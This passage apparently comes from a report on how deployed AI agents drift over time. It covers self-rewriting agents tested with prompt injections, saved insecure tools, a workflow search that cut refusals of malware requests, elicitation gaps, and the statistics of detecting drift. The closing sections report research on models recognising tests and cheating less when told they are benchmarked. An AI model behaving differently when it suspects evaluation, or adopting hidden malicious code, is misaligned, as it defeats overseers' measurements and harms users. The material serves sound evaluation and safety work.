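An agent that rewrites itself does not always become less safe. Liu and colleagues put agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. Some of the agents rewrote the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages to hijack an agent. With the rewritten file, fewer attacks succeeded against each model, though for two of them the difference was a single attack. The improvement may have come from what the agents read, since a third of Moltbook's most popular posts discussed safety, and different reading might have led to a different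 result.

The same experiment showed that such changes are hard to log, because the agents stored what they learned in six forms, including new text files, log files, skill files and edits to Python code. An operator who kept a history of only the memory file would have missed much of what they learned.

### Tools the agent makes or adopts

An agent that writes a small program for one task can save it as a tool for later ones. Suppose the invoice agent writes a function that reads dates as day, month, year, and saves it. The function works for months. Then the firm takes on a client with American suppliers. The agent finds the saved tool, called "read invoice date", uses it, and records an invoice due on 4 May as due on 5 April. The tool has not changed, but a choice the agent made in one task has caused an error in another.

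Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive and could save the code as a tool. It then had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach a protected system file. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. Sometimes the saved tool was insecure, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it.

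This experiment did not include agents that write fresh code each time, which might have made the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues found unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases with newer models and reported a rate of zero before the agents could save tools. But they counted a case only if the agent reused a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools would almost certainly have scored zero. Both studies show that agents often save and reuse insecure tools, but not how much of the danger comes from saving them.

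Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn each project into a tool. The most careful model refused 7.3% of the time. When told to check the project for safety first, it refused 69% of the time, so it could often recognise the danger but did not look for it unprompted. Liu and colleagues found that a similar reminder cut the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro accepted such code from 95% to 3%, but cut Kimi K2's rate only from 88% to 87%.

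Operators can notice a new tool more easily than a new memory, because adding a tool changes the fingerprint of the agent's tool list. The date function would be harder to catch, since it was already on the list and only the invoices had changed.

### Revised workflows

Some systems also search for better ways to organise their own work. AFlow starts with a simple workflow, tries variations, and keeps the ones that score best. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems. The winning workflow, which looks harmless, asked the model for three separate answers and then had it choose the best.

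On the malware requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step chose among three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one, and a working program has more detail than a refusal. If the three answers were independent and the final step always preferred a program, the refusal rate would fall to 0.363³, or about 5%. Answers to the same request tend to agree, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that a selection step could cause most of the drop in refusals by itself, even if it looks sensible. An instruction to consider safety when choosing raised refusals only to 13.1%.

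The same thing could happen with invoices if the firm's agent drafted each entry three times and kept the most complete draft. On a poor scan, two drafts might leave the unreadable amount blank while the third contained a guess, and the workflow would keep the guess. Drafting three times might well make the agent more accurate on clear scans, so its average accuracy could rise while guessed amounts, the worst kind of error, became more common.

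### The Agent Drift simulation

None of these experiments shows how many days or tasks it takes for a firm's agent to change. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that detectable drift emerged after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from a simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, in which several agents passed work to one another. The agents imitated the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude models, and the correct answers came from the simulation's own settings.

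Rath scored each workflow with an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of twelve measures that runs from 0 to 1. Consistency of responses counts for 30%, tool use for 25%, coordination between agents for 25%, and measures such as answer length, errors and human corrections for the remaining 20%. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath generally defines drift as a score below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions, but the median of 73 is based on a score below 0.85, and the performance comparison counts systems below 0.70 as drifted. In that comparison, stable systems succeeded at 87.3% of tasks and drifted systems at 50.6%.

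These numbers describe what would happen if agents behaved as the simulation assumes. Rath offers the simulation's parameters only on request, so a reader cannot tell from the paper how much of the decline was built in. The p-values do not show this either, because they measure only the variation between simulated runs. The paper is also easy to misread because it refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months and to data from financial services, although the abstract and methods make clear that the work is a simulation.

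The paper is still useful as a list of things to measure and hypotheses to test. For instance, it is plausible that an agent's outputs become its later inputs and that small faults build on each other. But the paper does not support retesting every 73 interactions. The invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices a week, or about 50 an hour in a 40-hour week, so even at one interaction per invoice the firm would have to retest it about every hour and a half.

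In experiments with real models, the speed of drift varied. Self-training eroded safety gradually, while one bad refund changed the customer-service agent within ten rounds. Zhao and colleagues tested their household agents every 20 steps and saw unsafe behaviour jump early, then stay high through runs of more than 800 steps. If that pattern is common, an operator should test soon after switching on an agent's memory rather than wait for the next scheduled check.

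### Decline that a restart removes

Some of what Rath describes would not last beyond a single session. In a long conversation, the harness keeps resending earlier turns to the model, so old results and dead ends fill more of what it reads, and its own mistakes become examples for later answers. OpenAI, for example, found that Codex became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised long conversations. If the agent saves nothing, starting a new session removes these effects. Lin and colleagues note that a reset also restores a static agent after an attack, but a self-evolving agent may have saved the attacker's instructions.

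The accounting firm could tell whether the conversation or the saved notes caused the trouble by running the same invoices through copies of its agent in the long-running session, in a new session with the notes, and in a new session without them. If the agent does well in the new session with the notes, the conversation caused the trouble. If it recovers only without the notes, they are the likely cause. If it does badly in all three sessions, the firm should look at the model, the harness or the invoices.

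Decline within a session and lasting change also need different remedies. For decline within a session, the firm can limit how long sessions run and record that limit in the capability profile, which otherwise describes only fresh sessions. For lasting change, the firm needs to retest the agent and perhaps restore an older copy of its memory. Decline within a session becomes lasting if the agent saves a summary at the end of a bad session, because the next session then begins with some of the same confusion.

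Saved state also affects how to run a verification event. If the firm retests a clean installation in June, it may get 93% again and learn nothing about the agent that has been working since March with hundreds of notes. It should test a copy that includes the current memory and stop that copy from saving anything during the test. Otherwise, the agent may remember the 400 test invoices and score higher next time without having improved.

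### What a profile can promise about an agent that learns

If an agent changes with every task, an exact profile can describe only a saved copy of it. The simplest solution is to keep the working agent identical to that copy by freezing its memory. New notes collect separately, and the firm tests a version that includes them and releases it if it passes. Learning then becomes an ordinary update with a date and a version number. Until the next release, though, the agent keeps repeating mistakes the clerk has already corrected, which defeats some of the purpose of having a memory.

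If the firm wants the agent to learn continuously, it can limit how the agent may change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Zhang and Zhang that ties such limits to permissions. A "transition envelope" lists the changes an agent may undergo while keeping a permission it already has, and an "effect ceiling" limits what that permission can ever allow. The invoice agent's envelope might include new notes about suppliers' invoice layouts but not new tools or changes to its own instructions. Its ceiling might allow it to draft entries but never to move money. A change outside the envelope would end the permission even if the agent stayed below the ceiling.

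The ceiling is more dependable than the envelope, provided that something outside the agent enforces it. An agent without credentials for the bank cannot make a payment, whatever its notes contain. A rule in the agent's own instructions is weaker, since some agents can rewrite their instructions. The envelope depends on someone judging in advance which changes are harmless, and the experiments with memory suggest that people will sometimes judge wrongly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, notes from harmless tasks made agents less safe.

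Neither limit guarantees that the agent will do its work well. The invoice agent could stay inside its envelope and below its ceiling while its success rate fell from 93% to 85%. The firm can track quality only by measuring it, and each measurement describes the agent as it was on that day.

Shao and colleagues recommend that operators log every change an agent makes to itself, test changes before they take effect, and keep tagged copies they can restore. Restoring only part of the agent may not fully undo a bad change. For example, a bad note may already have shaped a tool or a workflow rule, and deleting the note leaves those in place. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found plenty of work on how a bad influence enters an agent's memory and how to block its immediate effects, but little on removing everything that resulted from it or checking whether the problem returns once the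 agent starts learning again.

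## Abilities that grow while the model stays the same

According to its March profile, the invoice agent could not read handwritten delivery notes, but a clerk later found a prompt that worked. If the firm then adds a tool that sharpens scanned pages, the agent could also read notes that no prompt would have helped it read in March, even though the model's weights have not changed since then.

What the deployment could have done on 1 March with the best possible prompting may differ from what the testers got it to do and from what users get it to do later. Users may do better than the profile because the testers missed something, as with the clerk's prompt, or because the users added something, such as the scanning tool. Only the additions count as capability drift, but both matter equally in judging whether an agent could do harm.

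Evaluators call the difference between what a model can do and what testers get it to do the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR found that on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than which version of the model was tested.

### Enhancements without retraining

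*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It compares them by converting each improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model that reaches a certain score with the technique, and C′ is the compute a model would need to reach the same score without it. In one example, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and submitted the one that a second model rated highest. The small model beat a model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 26.

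Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while the one-time computation required was typically under 1% of that used in the original training. The gains varied widely, from nothing on translation for a model that had learned to use tools to more than 3,900 on following instructions for training on human feedback. The 3,900 figure is probably inflated, because the training optimised the same human preferences that the researchers used to measure the gain.

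Only some of these techniques leave the model's weights unchanged. Among those, showing the model a few solved examples gave a gain of more than 26 on one benchmark. Asking it to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, though Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains in more recent models. An agent harness called LATS gave a gain of more than 10 on programming problems but used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

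These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks that suit their own techniques. The measure also fails for tasks that no model can do without a harness, which include most of the work agents do. More recent studies therefore compare agents directly, holding the model fixed.

### More tokens and more attempts

The most thorough study of computation per task is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using one simple harness. They raised the token budget well above the usual level, had the model summarise its earlier work when the context filled up, and let it submit up to 999 answers. Each model did every task five times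 with feedback on whether each answer was right and five times without it. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
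| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a great deal, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Budgets can still matter on the programming benchmarks despite the small gains there, because testers already use large ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but the models still gained almost nothing from a larger one.

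Cybersecurity shows the largest effect. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

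More attempts also raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues compared a model's first answer with the best result it eventually reached, and found that repeated submissions added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 if it did not. These scores count a task as solved if any submission was correct, which fits the situation of an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, better than that of the accounting firm, which has to enter one amount in its ledger.

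If an agent succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

### New harnesses

In December 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests agents, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in the team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, got the higher score within days of the team's test. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, correcting grading errors and removing one impossible task then raised the score to 95%, but this changed the measurement, not the agent. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse in Claude Code than in the team's harness, so its results would not have predicted the jump.

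One new harness can also raise the scores of several models that testers have already checked. *StarHarness* (2026) used an automated search to improve a harness with GPT-5.4, then gave the finished harness to other models without adapting it. On ITBench, a benchmark of IT work, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 33.1% to 79.4%. Every model gained, and the smallest gain in ten comparisons was 10.7 points. Such figures may be somewhat optimistic, because in 115 of 162 runs of *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, the final harness scored lower on new tasks than the best score seen during the search.

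Other tests found no gain from a different harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses, which it had not tuned for any family of models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, which is effectively a tie, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result for Claude Code. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), none of the ten new harnesses tried with DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat the starting harness's score of 70.8%.

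Gains most likely depend on how much the first harness was holding the model back. The Princeton team suspected that its harness's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered Opus 4.5. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) deliberately limited a coding agent's context window to 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent got stuck raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

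*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses. The widest gap between harnesses on the harder questions was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study. This contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would gain less from a better harness. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and including them reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

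Most of these studies compare harnesses at about the same time, so they show how much a harness can matter, not how fast harnesses improve. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on 50 programming tasks in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness. They found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, although later releases used almost twice as many tokens. Ordinary updates may therefore add little ability, while switching to a much better harness can add a lot at once.

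### Why an upper bound expires

These results matter most when someone concludes that an agent is safe because it is unable to do something harmful. The case for putting an expiry date on that conclusion, even if the weights never change, runs as follows:

1. The conclusion needs an upper bound on what anyone with access will get the agent to do.
2. A test shows only what the testers got it to do, which is a lower bound.
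3. The test result can stand in for an upper bound only if the testers' elicitation was at least as good as any user's will be while people rely on the conclusion.
4. Elicitation improves after the test.

The longer people rely on the test, the less likely it is that the testers' methods are still the best, so the bound expires.

OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A test may understate a model's abilities even on the day it is run. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training a model on human demonstrations can fail to bring out its full ability if the model would do better with a strategy no human would use.

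The argument is weaker when safety rests on limits outside the model, such as the invoice agent's lack of bank credentials. The firm also chooses the harness, the tools and the token budget, so outsiders have few ways to bring out new abilities. A supplier could still hide instructions in an invoice, however. A model that anyone can use through an API is much more exposed. If its weights are public, users can also retrain it, and nobody can withdraw it.

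The argument also doesn't affect claims that an agent is good enough. The firm needs a success rate of at least 90%, and discovering a better prompt in June would not push the rate below that. For ordinary work, a profile that understates an agent's abilities mostly causes the firm to miss opportunities.

The weakest premise is that elicitation improves. It clearly does in some cases, but METR's comparison and the Qwen Code releases show that it can stay flat for a particular model and set of tasks. The argument therefore shows that an upper bound needs a date, but how long the bound holds has to be measured.

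### How large a safety margin has to be

An obvious reply is to allow for later gains at the first test. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers act at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. If s is the measured score, e is what the testers may have missed, g(t) is the gain from better elicitation by time t, and L is the dangerous level, the conclusion holds as long as

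s + e + g(t) < L.

The margin, L − s, has to be large enough to cover both e and g(t), but it is hard to establish that it is.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, which would be about 5.4 here. If the dangerous level is 20%, the test at 2 million tokens shows a margin of 15 points, which a user would exhaust with about 14 million tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million cost about $10 on average, so a user could afford this on the day of the test. The margin fails here because e was too large, and the remedy is a better test. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when it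 gets more computation.

Suppose instead that users can afford only 2 million tokens at first, and the price halves every year. The same money then buys twice as many tokens each year, and the 15-point margin lasts a little under three years. But costs can also fall suddenly. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that changing the harness could make the same accuracy up to about 100 times cheaper. If users spent even a tenfold saving on longer runs, they would gain about 18 points, which would use up the margin at once.

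To set a margin, an evaluator needs to know the dangerous level on the test's scale, how much the testers probably missed, who will have access and what they can spend, and how quickly elicitation will improve. The last is the hardest to find out. Davidson and colleagues listed both the rate of improvement and any ceiling on the combined gains as open questions in 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues still lacked enough data over time to say how harnesses had improved or how much room for improvement remained.

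METR (2024) tried to measure the possible gains with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the agents' performance by 26 points, while METR's own changes to prompts and tools produced smaller gains that could be due to chance. OpenAI's training changed the weights, so only the smaller gains are relevant to a frozen model. Those gains suggest that a modest safety margin would be enough, but the StarHarness results suggest that a very large one is needed. If the dangerous level on ITBench had been 50%, GPT-5.4-mini would have seemed safe at 17 points below that level, then risen to 29 points above it.

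No single margin fits both results. A margin is more believable if testers have already tried several good harnesses, raised the budget until the score stopped rising, and counted rare successes. Davidson and colleagues note that the margin can be smaller if the provider can see how people use the model and cut off access.

Even then, a margin needs an expiry date. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its finding of low risk partly on an aggressive extrapolation of progress over the next six months, and warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend. That forecast covered further development in general, but the same approach would work for a single frozen model. If better elicitation adds about two points a month to the model's score, a 12-point margin lasts about six months, unless someone releases a much better harness first.

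## Telling a changed agent from a changed measurement

Suppose the accounting firm repeats its test in June and the invoice agent scores 90%, down from 93% in March. The agent may have got worse. But the firm may also have drawn harder invoices by chance, graded them more strictly or altered the test.

Zhang and Esposito, who followed a job-interviewing agent for five months in *Reliability of AI Agents*, separate these possibilities with a simple equation:

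yᵢᵣₜ = θₜ + γᵣ + εᵢᵣₜ.

Here y is the score that rater r gives the agent's work on task i in week t. The agent's true state that week is θ, and the rater's severity is γ, which is lower for a stricter rater. The last term, ε, is noise from anything specific to that task and attempt. The rater can be a clerk, a script that compares entries with an answer key, or a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's work.

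Capability drift changes an agent's underlying capability, θ, but the firm sees only the agent's score on a check, y. Scores can differ between two checks even if θ has stayed the same, and a change in θ can leave the score unchanged if something else offsets it.

### How many tasks a check needs

Noise averages out as the number of tasks grows, but slowly. Suppose the agent gets 80% of poorly scanned invoices right, and the firm wants to know if that rate has fallen to 75%. By the usual standards, a check should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and catch a real fall 80% of the time. If the firm draws separate invoices for the two checks, each needs about

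n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

invoices, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 80% and 75%, this is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

| Fall in the success rate | Tasks needed in each check |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 |

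Detecting a fall half as large requires roughly four times as many tasks. The firm's March test included only 80 difficult invoices of all kinds, so it could reliably detect only a very large fall on poor scans. Even with 400 poor scans in each check, the firm would notice a five-point fall only about 40% of the time. "No significant change" in a small check is weak evidence that nothing changed, so the firm should also record the smallest fall the check could reliably detect.

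The March result has a margin of error. Treating it as exact would cut the June sample to about 530, but would ignore that error. The March result may well also be biased upwards. If the firm tried ten prompts in March and kept the one with the best score, that score was probably partly luck, and the next score will tend to be lower even if the agent has not changed.

Measuring rare failures requires especially large samples. The last batch in Zhang and Esposito's data was incomplete, with 35 interviews and no critical failures, and the interviewing firm's summary showed a rate of zero. Two weeks earlier, their smoothed estimate of the critical failure rate had been 2.5%. At that rate, 35 interviews would include no critical failures about 41% of the time.

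### Running each task more than once

Agents also vary when they repeat the same task. In a summary of their work on agent reliability, Princeton researchers report that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order and use very different amounts of computation. Some models are also sensitive to superficial rewording of their instructions, so a tester who makes small changes to the wording of a test between two checks can produce what looks like drift.

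The researchers recommend running each task several times, deliberately varying the wording, and repeating the process at regular intervals. But running the same tasks more times reduces the error only up to a point. In March, 36 of the firm's 400 invoices came out right in some attempts and wrong in others. Judging by those counts, run-to-run variation made up a little under half of the variance of a single attempt. Running each invoice three times cut the standard error from about 1.3 percentage points to 1.1. No number of runs could have brought it below 0.9, because the firm might still have picked 400 unusually easy or hard invoices. Running 1,200 different invoices once each would have taken the same number of runs and cut the error to about 0.7.

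Extra runs are more useful if the firm keeps the same invoices for the next check, since each invoice's difficulty then cancels out. If the agent had not changed, its March and June scores on the same 400 invoices, with three runs each time, would differ by less than 1.4 points 95% of the time. With 400 new invoices in June, that limit would rise to 2.9 points. A fall from 93% to 90% would be well over the first limit but barely over the second.

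However, the comparison applies only to those 400 invoices. If a change affects some kinds of invoice much more than others, the sample may contain too many or too few of the most affected kinds. Reusing the same invoices also gives the agent and its developers more chances to adapt to the test.

### Two reviewers of one interviewing agent

Reviews of the interviewing agent, Zara, show how much a change of rater can matter. Zara conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each interview, including conversation structure, delays before the agent spoke, frozen video and audio quality. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index, measured in standard deviations.

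Reviewer A scored interviews from every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch. B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for this difference, the index rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month. Without the adjustment, it rose by only 0.002 a month, which would suggest that five months of engineering had achieved nothing.

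A was working alone on 9 May. On 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 interviews, or 43%, and B's severity lowered the August average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. The adjusted index rose by 0.48 between the two dates, so the raw average rose by only 0.13, allowing for rounding. Across the whole study, the batch date explained 1.4% of the variation in individual scores. The batch date and the reviewer's identity together explained 16.2%.

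Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment because the reviewers overlapped. Within a batch, A and B scored the same agent, so θ cancels and the difference between their averages is the difference in severity, γ_B − γ_A. From one batch to the next, A's severity cancels, so the change in A's average is the change in the agent. If A had left on 20 May and B had started the next day, the firm would have seen a sudden drop and could not have told from the scores whether the agent or the reviewer was responsible.

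No reviewer has to stay for the whole period. If reviewer A overlaps with B in May and B overlaps with C in July, the firm can compare A's scores with C's through B, although each overlap adds some error.

The method works only if the firm does not give one reviewer the harder interviews and each reviewer's severity stays about the same. The gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations in the nine batches they shared, which is more variation than chance would explain but small compared with the gap itself. Zhang and Esposito got a similar trend of 0.124 a month from A's unadjusted scores alone.

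Neither check would show whether both reviewers had become more lenient, as people may when they get used to a system's quirks. The firm could test for that by mixing some undated March recordings into the August batch. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is evidence of improvement that did not depend on the reviewers.

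A single correction for severity would not have been enough, because B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. The two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen, and B reported critical failures in fewer interviews than A (2.0% against 5.0%). The reviewers disagreed most when they had to judge degree, such as how long a pause is too long. A firm can avoid some of this disagreement by asking reviewers whether the pause lasted more than three seconds.

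### A new judge model is a new rater

Many firms use judge models because people are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of outputs. Zhang and Esposito note that judge models, like human graders, differ in severity and that their behaviour changes between versions, so "a judge version is a rater". Changing the version therefore affects scores in the same way as changing raters.

A judge model is easier to correct for than a person, because the firm can have it grade old work again. Suppose the invoice agent writes a short explanation of each entry and a judge model decides whether it is adequate. In March the judge passes 90% of the explanations. By June the provider has withdrawn that version, and its replacement passes 85% of that month's explanations. When the firm has the new judge grade the stored March explanations, it passes 83%. The new judge is therefore seven points stricter,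 and the agent has improved by two points, although the raw pass rate fell by five.

This works only if the firm kept the March explanations. If the firm can still use the old judge, it should also have that judge grade the June explanations, since the new judge may be strict about some writing styles and lenient about others. If the old judge passes 92% of the June explanations, both judges show the same two-point improvement. If their scores move in opposite directions, a person needs to read some of the explanations.

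Like any other model a firm rents through an API, a judge can also change without a new version number. The firm can detect this by having the judge regrade the same few hundred stored outputs at every check. Those outputs never change, so if their scores move by more than the judge's usual run-to-run variation, the judge has changed. Regrading them would also reveal a change in a grading script or an answer key.

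### When the test or the work changes

Correcting a test can also look like progress in the agent, as it did with CORE-Bench. According to the Princeton summary, safety and predictability scores improve almost universally on a subset of tasks from which testers have removed the grading errors. The firm should treat a corrected test like a new reviewer, running the old and new versions on the same agent in the same week and using the difference to adjust later comparisons.

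Leaked test answers usually raise scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how this happens with BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web. People post answers in academic papers, blogs and discussions of code, and a model can find them while searching during the test. Anthropic also found cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. If answers spread between two checks, the later score rises even if the model searches no better than before, and the leak can also hide a real decline in its ability.

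The accounting firm's invoices are private, but its staff could cause a similar problem. If they adjust the prompt after every check until the failed invoices pass, the agent might reach 97% on the 400 test invoices and stay at 93% on everything else. The firm can check for this by running the agent on a fresh sample from recent weeks. A clear gap in accuracy between the old and new invoices, after allowing for any difference in difficulty, suggests that the old test is no longer informative.

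A fresh sample can also mislead, because the work may have changed. Suppose the agent's accuracy falls from 85% to 75% on difficult invoices and stays at 95% on standard ones. In the same month, the share of difficult invoices falls from a fifth to a tenth. The score on a fresh sample is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%, the same as in March. On the March mix it would have been 91%. Because the firm records results by type, it can calculate both scores, using the March mix to check whether the agent has changed and the current mix to measure how well it does the present work.

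Zhang and Esposito could not make that correction because they did not know what kind of job each interview in their sample was for. Company records showed the share of software jobs among all interviews rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of the applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% of those for jobs posted in August. Zhang and Esposito think a change in the candidates is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, partly because scores rose most on the aspects that engineers had worked on, but they cannot rule out that it explains some of it.

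Recording equipment can fail too. When a candidate lost connection and rejoined, Zara's recording system could start a second recording that overwrote the first. A reviewer watching the damaged file might have reported a critical failure in an interview that had gone well.

Finally, the agent may change in ways that the test does not measure. The interviewing firm also had reviewers score a pre-release version of Zara. Between May and early July, their overall impression of it fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, but the nine detailed scores hardly moved. The firm learned of the problem only because reviewers had also rated their overall impression. Bajaj cites a similar case, from a study by Pandey, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. More tasks would not have helped in either case, because the detailed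 scores and the accuracy figure were already precise but did not measure what had changed.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way during a test as at other times. That assumption is getting harder to defend because models can often detect tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

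The models used as raters can also bias measurements of test recognition. Every model that Li and colleagues tried judged one Claude model's sessions to be the most like real use, so a comparison could be wrong simply because of which model produced the real-use records. The results show only how well models can recognize tests when asked directly. A model at work may never consider whether it is being tested, or may notice that it is and carry on as usual.

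Testers can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, using only the models' internal activity.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators found signs in 43% of their audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, which readers would need to know to correct the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee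 AI systems are weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's sense that it was in a test. In some, the model's behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In others, adding or deleting a model's written remarks about being tested made little difference to its answers.

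*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) may explain some of the disagreement. It compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. So a model's score may depend less on whether it recognises the test than on what it thinks the tester wants.

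### Why repeating the same test does not remove the problem

A firm might hope that test recognition cancels out, as a strict reviewer's severity does when the same reviewer scores every batch. If b is the difference that recognition makes to the score, the equation becomes

y = θ + γ + b + ε.

If b were the same in March and June, the change in the score would still show the change in the agent. But b depends on the model, so a new version can change it.

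*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that suggests how large the change can be. Agents were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. A firm that ran the test with the line would measure a 46-point drop in cheating between versions, compared with 23 points without it. Half of the apparent improvement would have come from a change in how the model responds to being told about a test, even though the firm had correctly given both versions the same test. The experiment used a single task, chosen because it showed the effect most clearly, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

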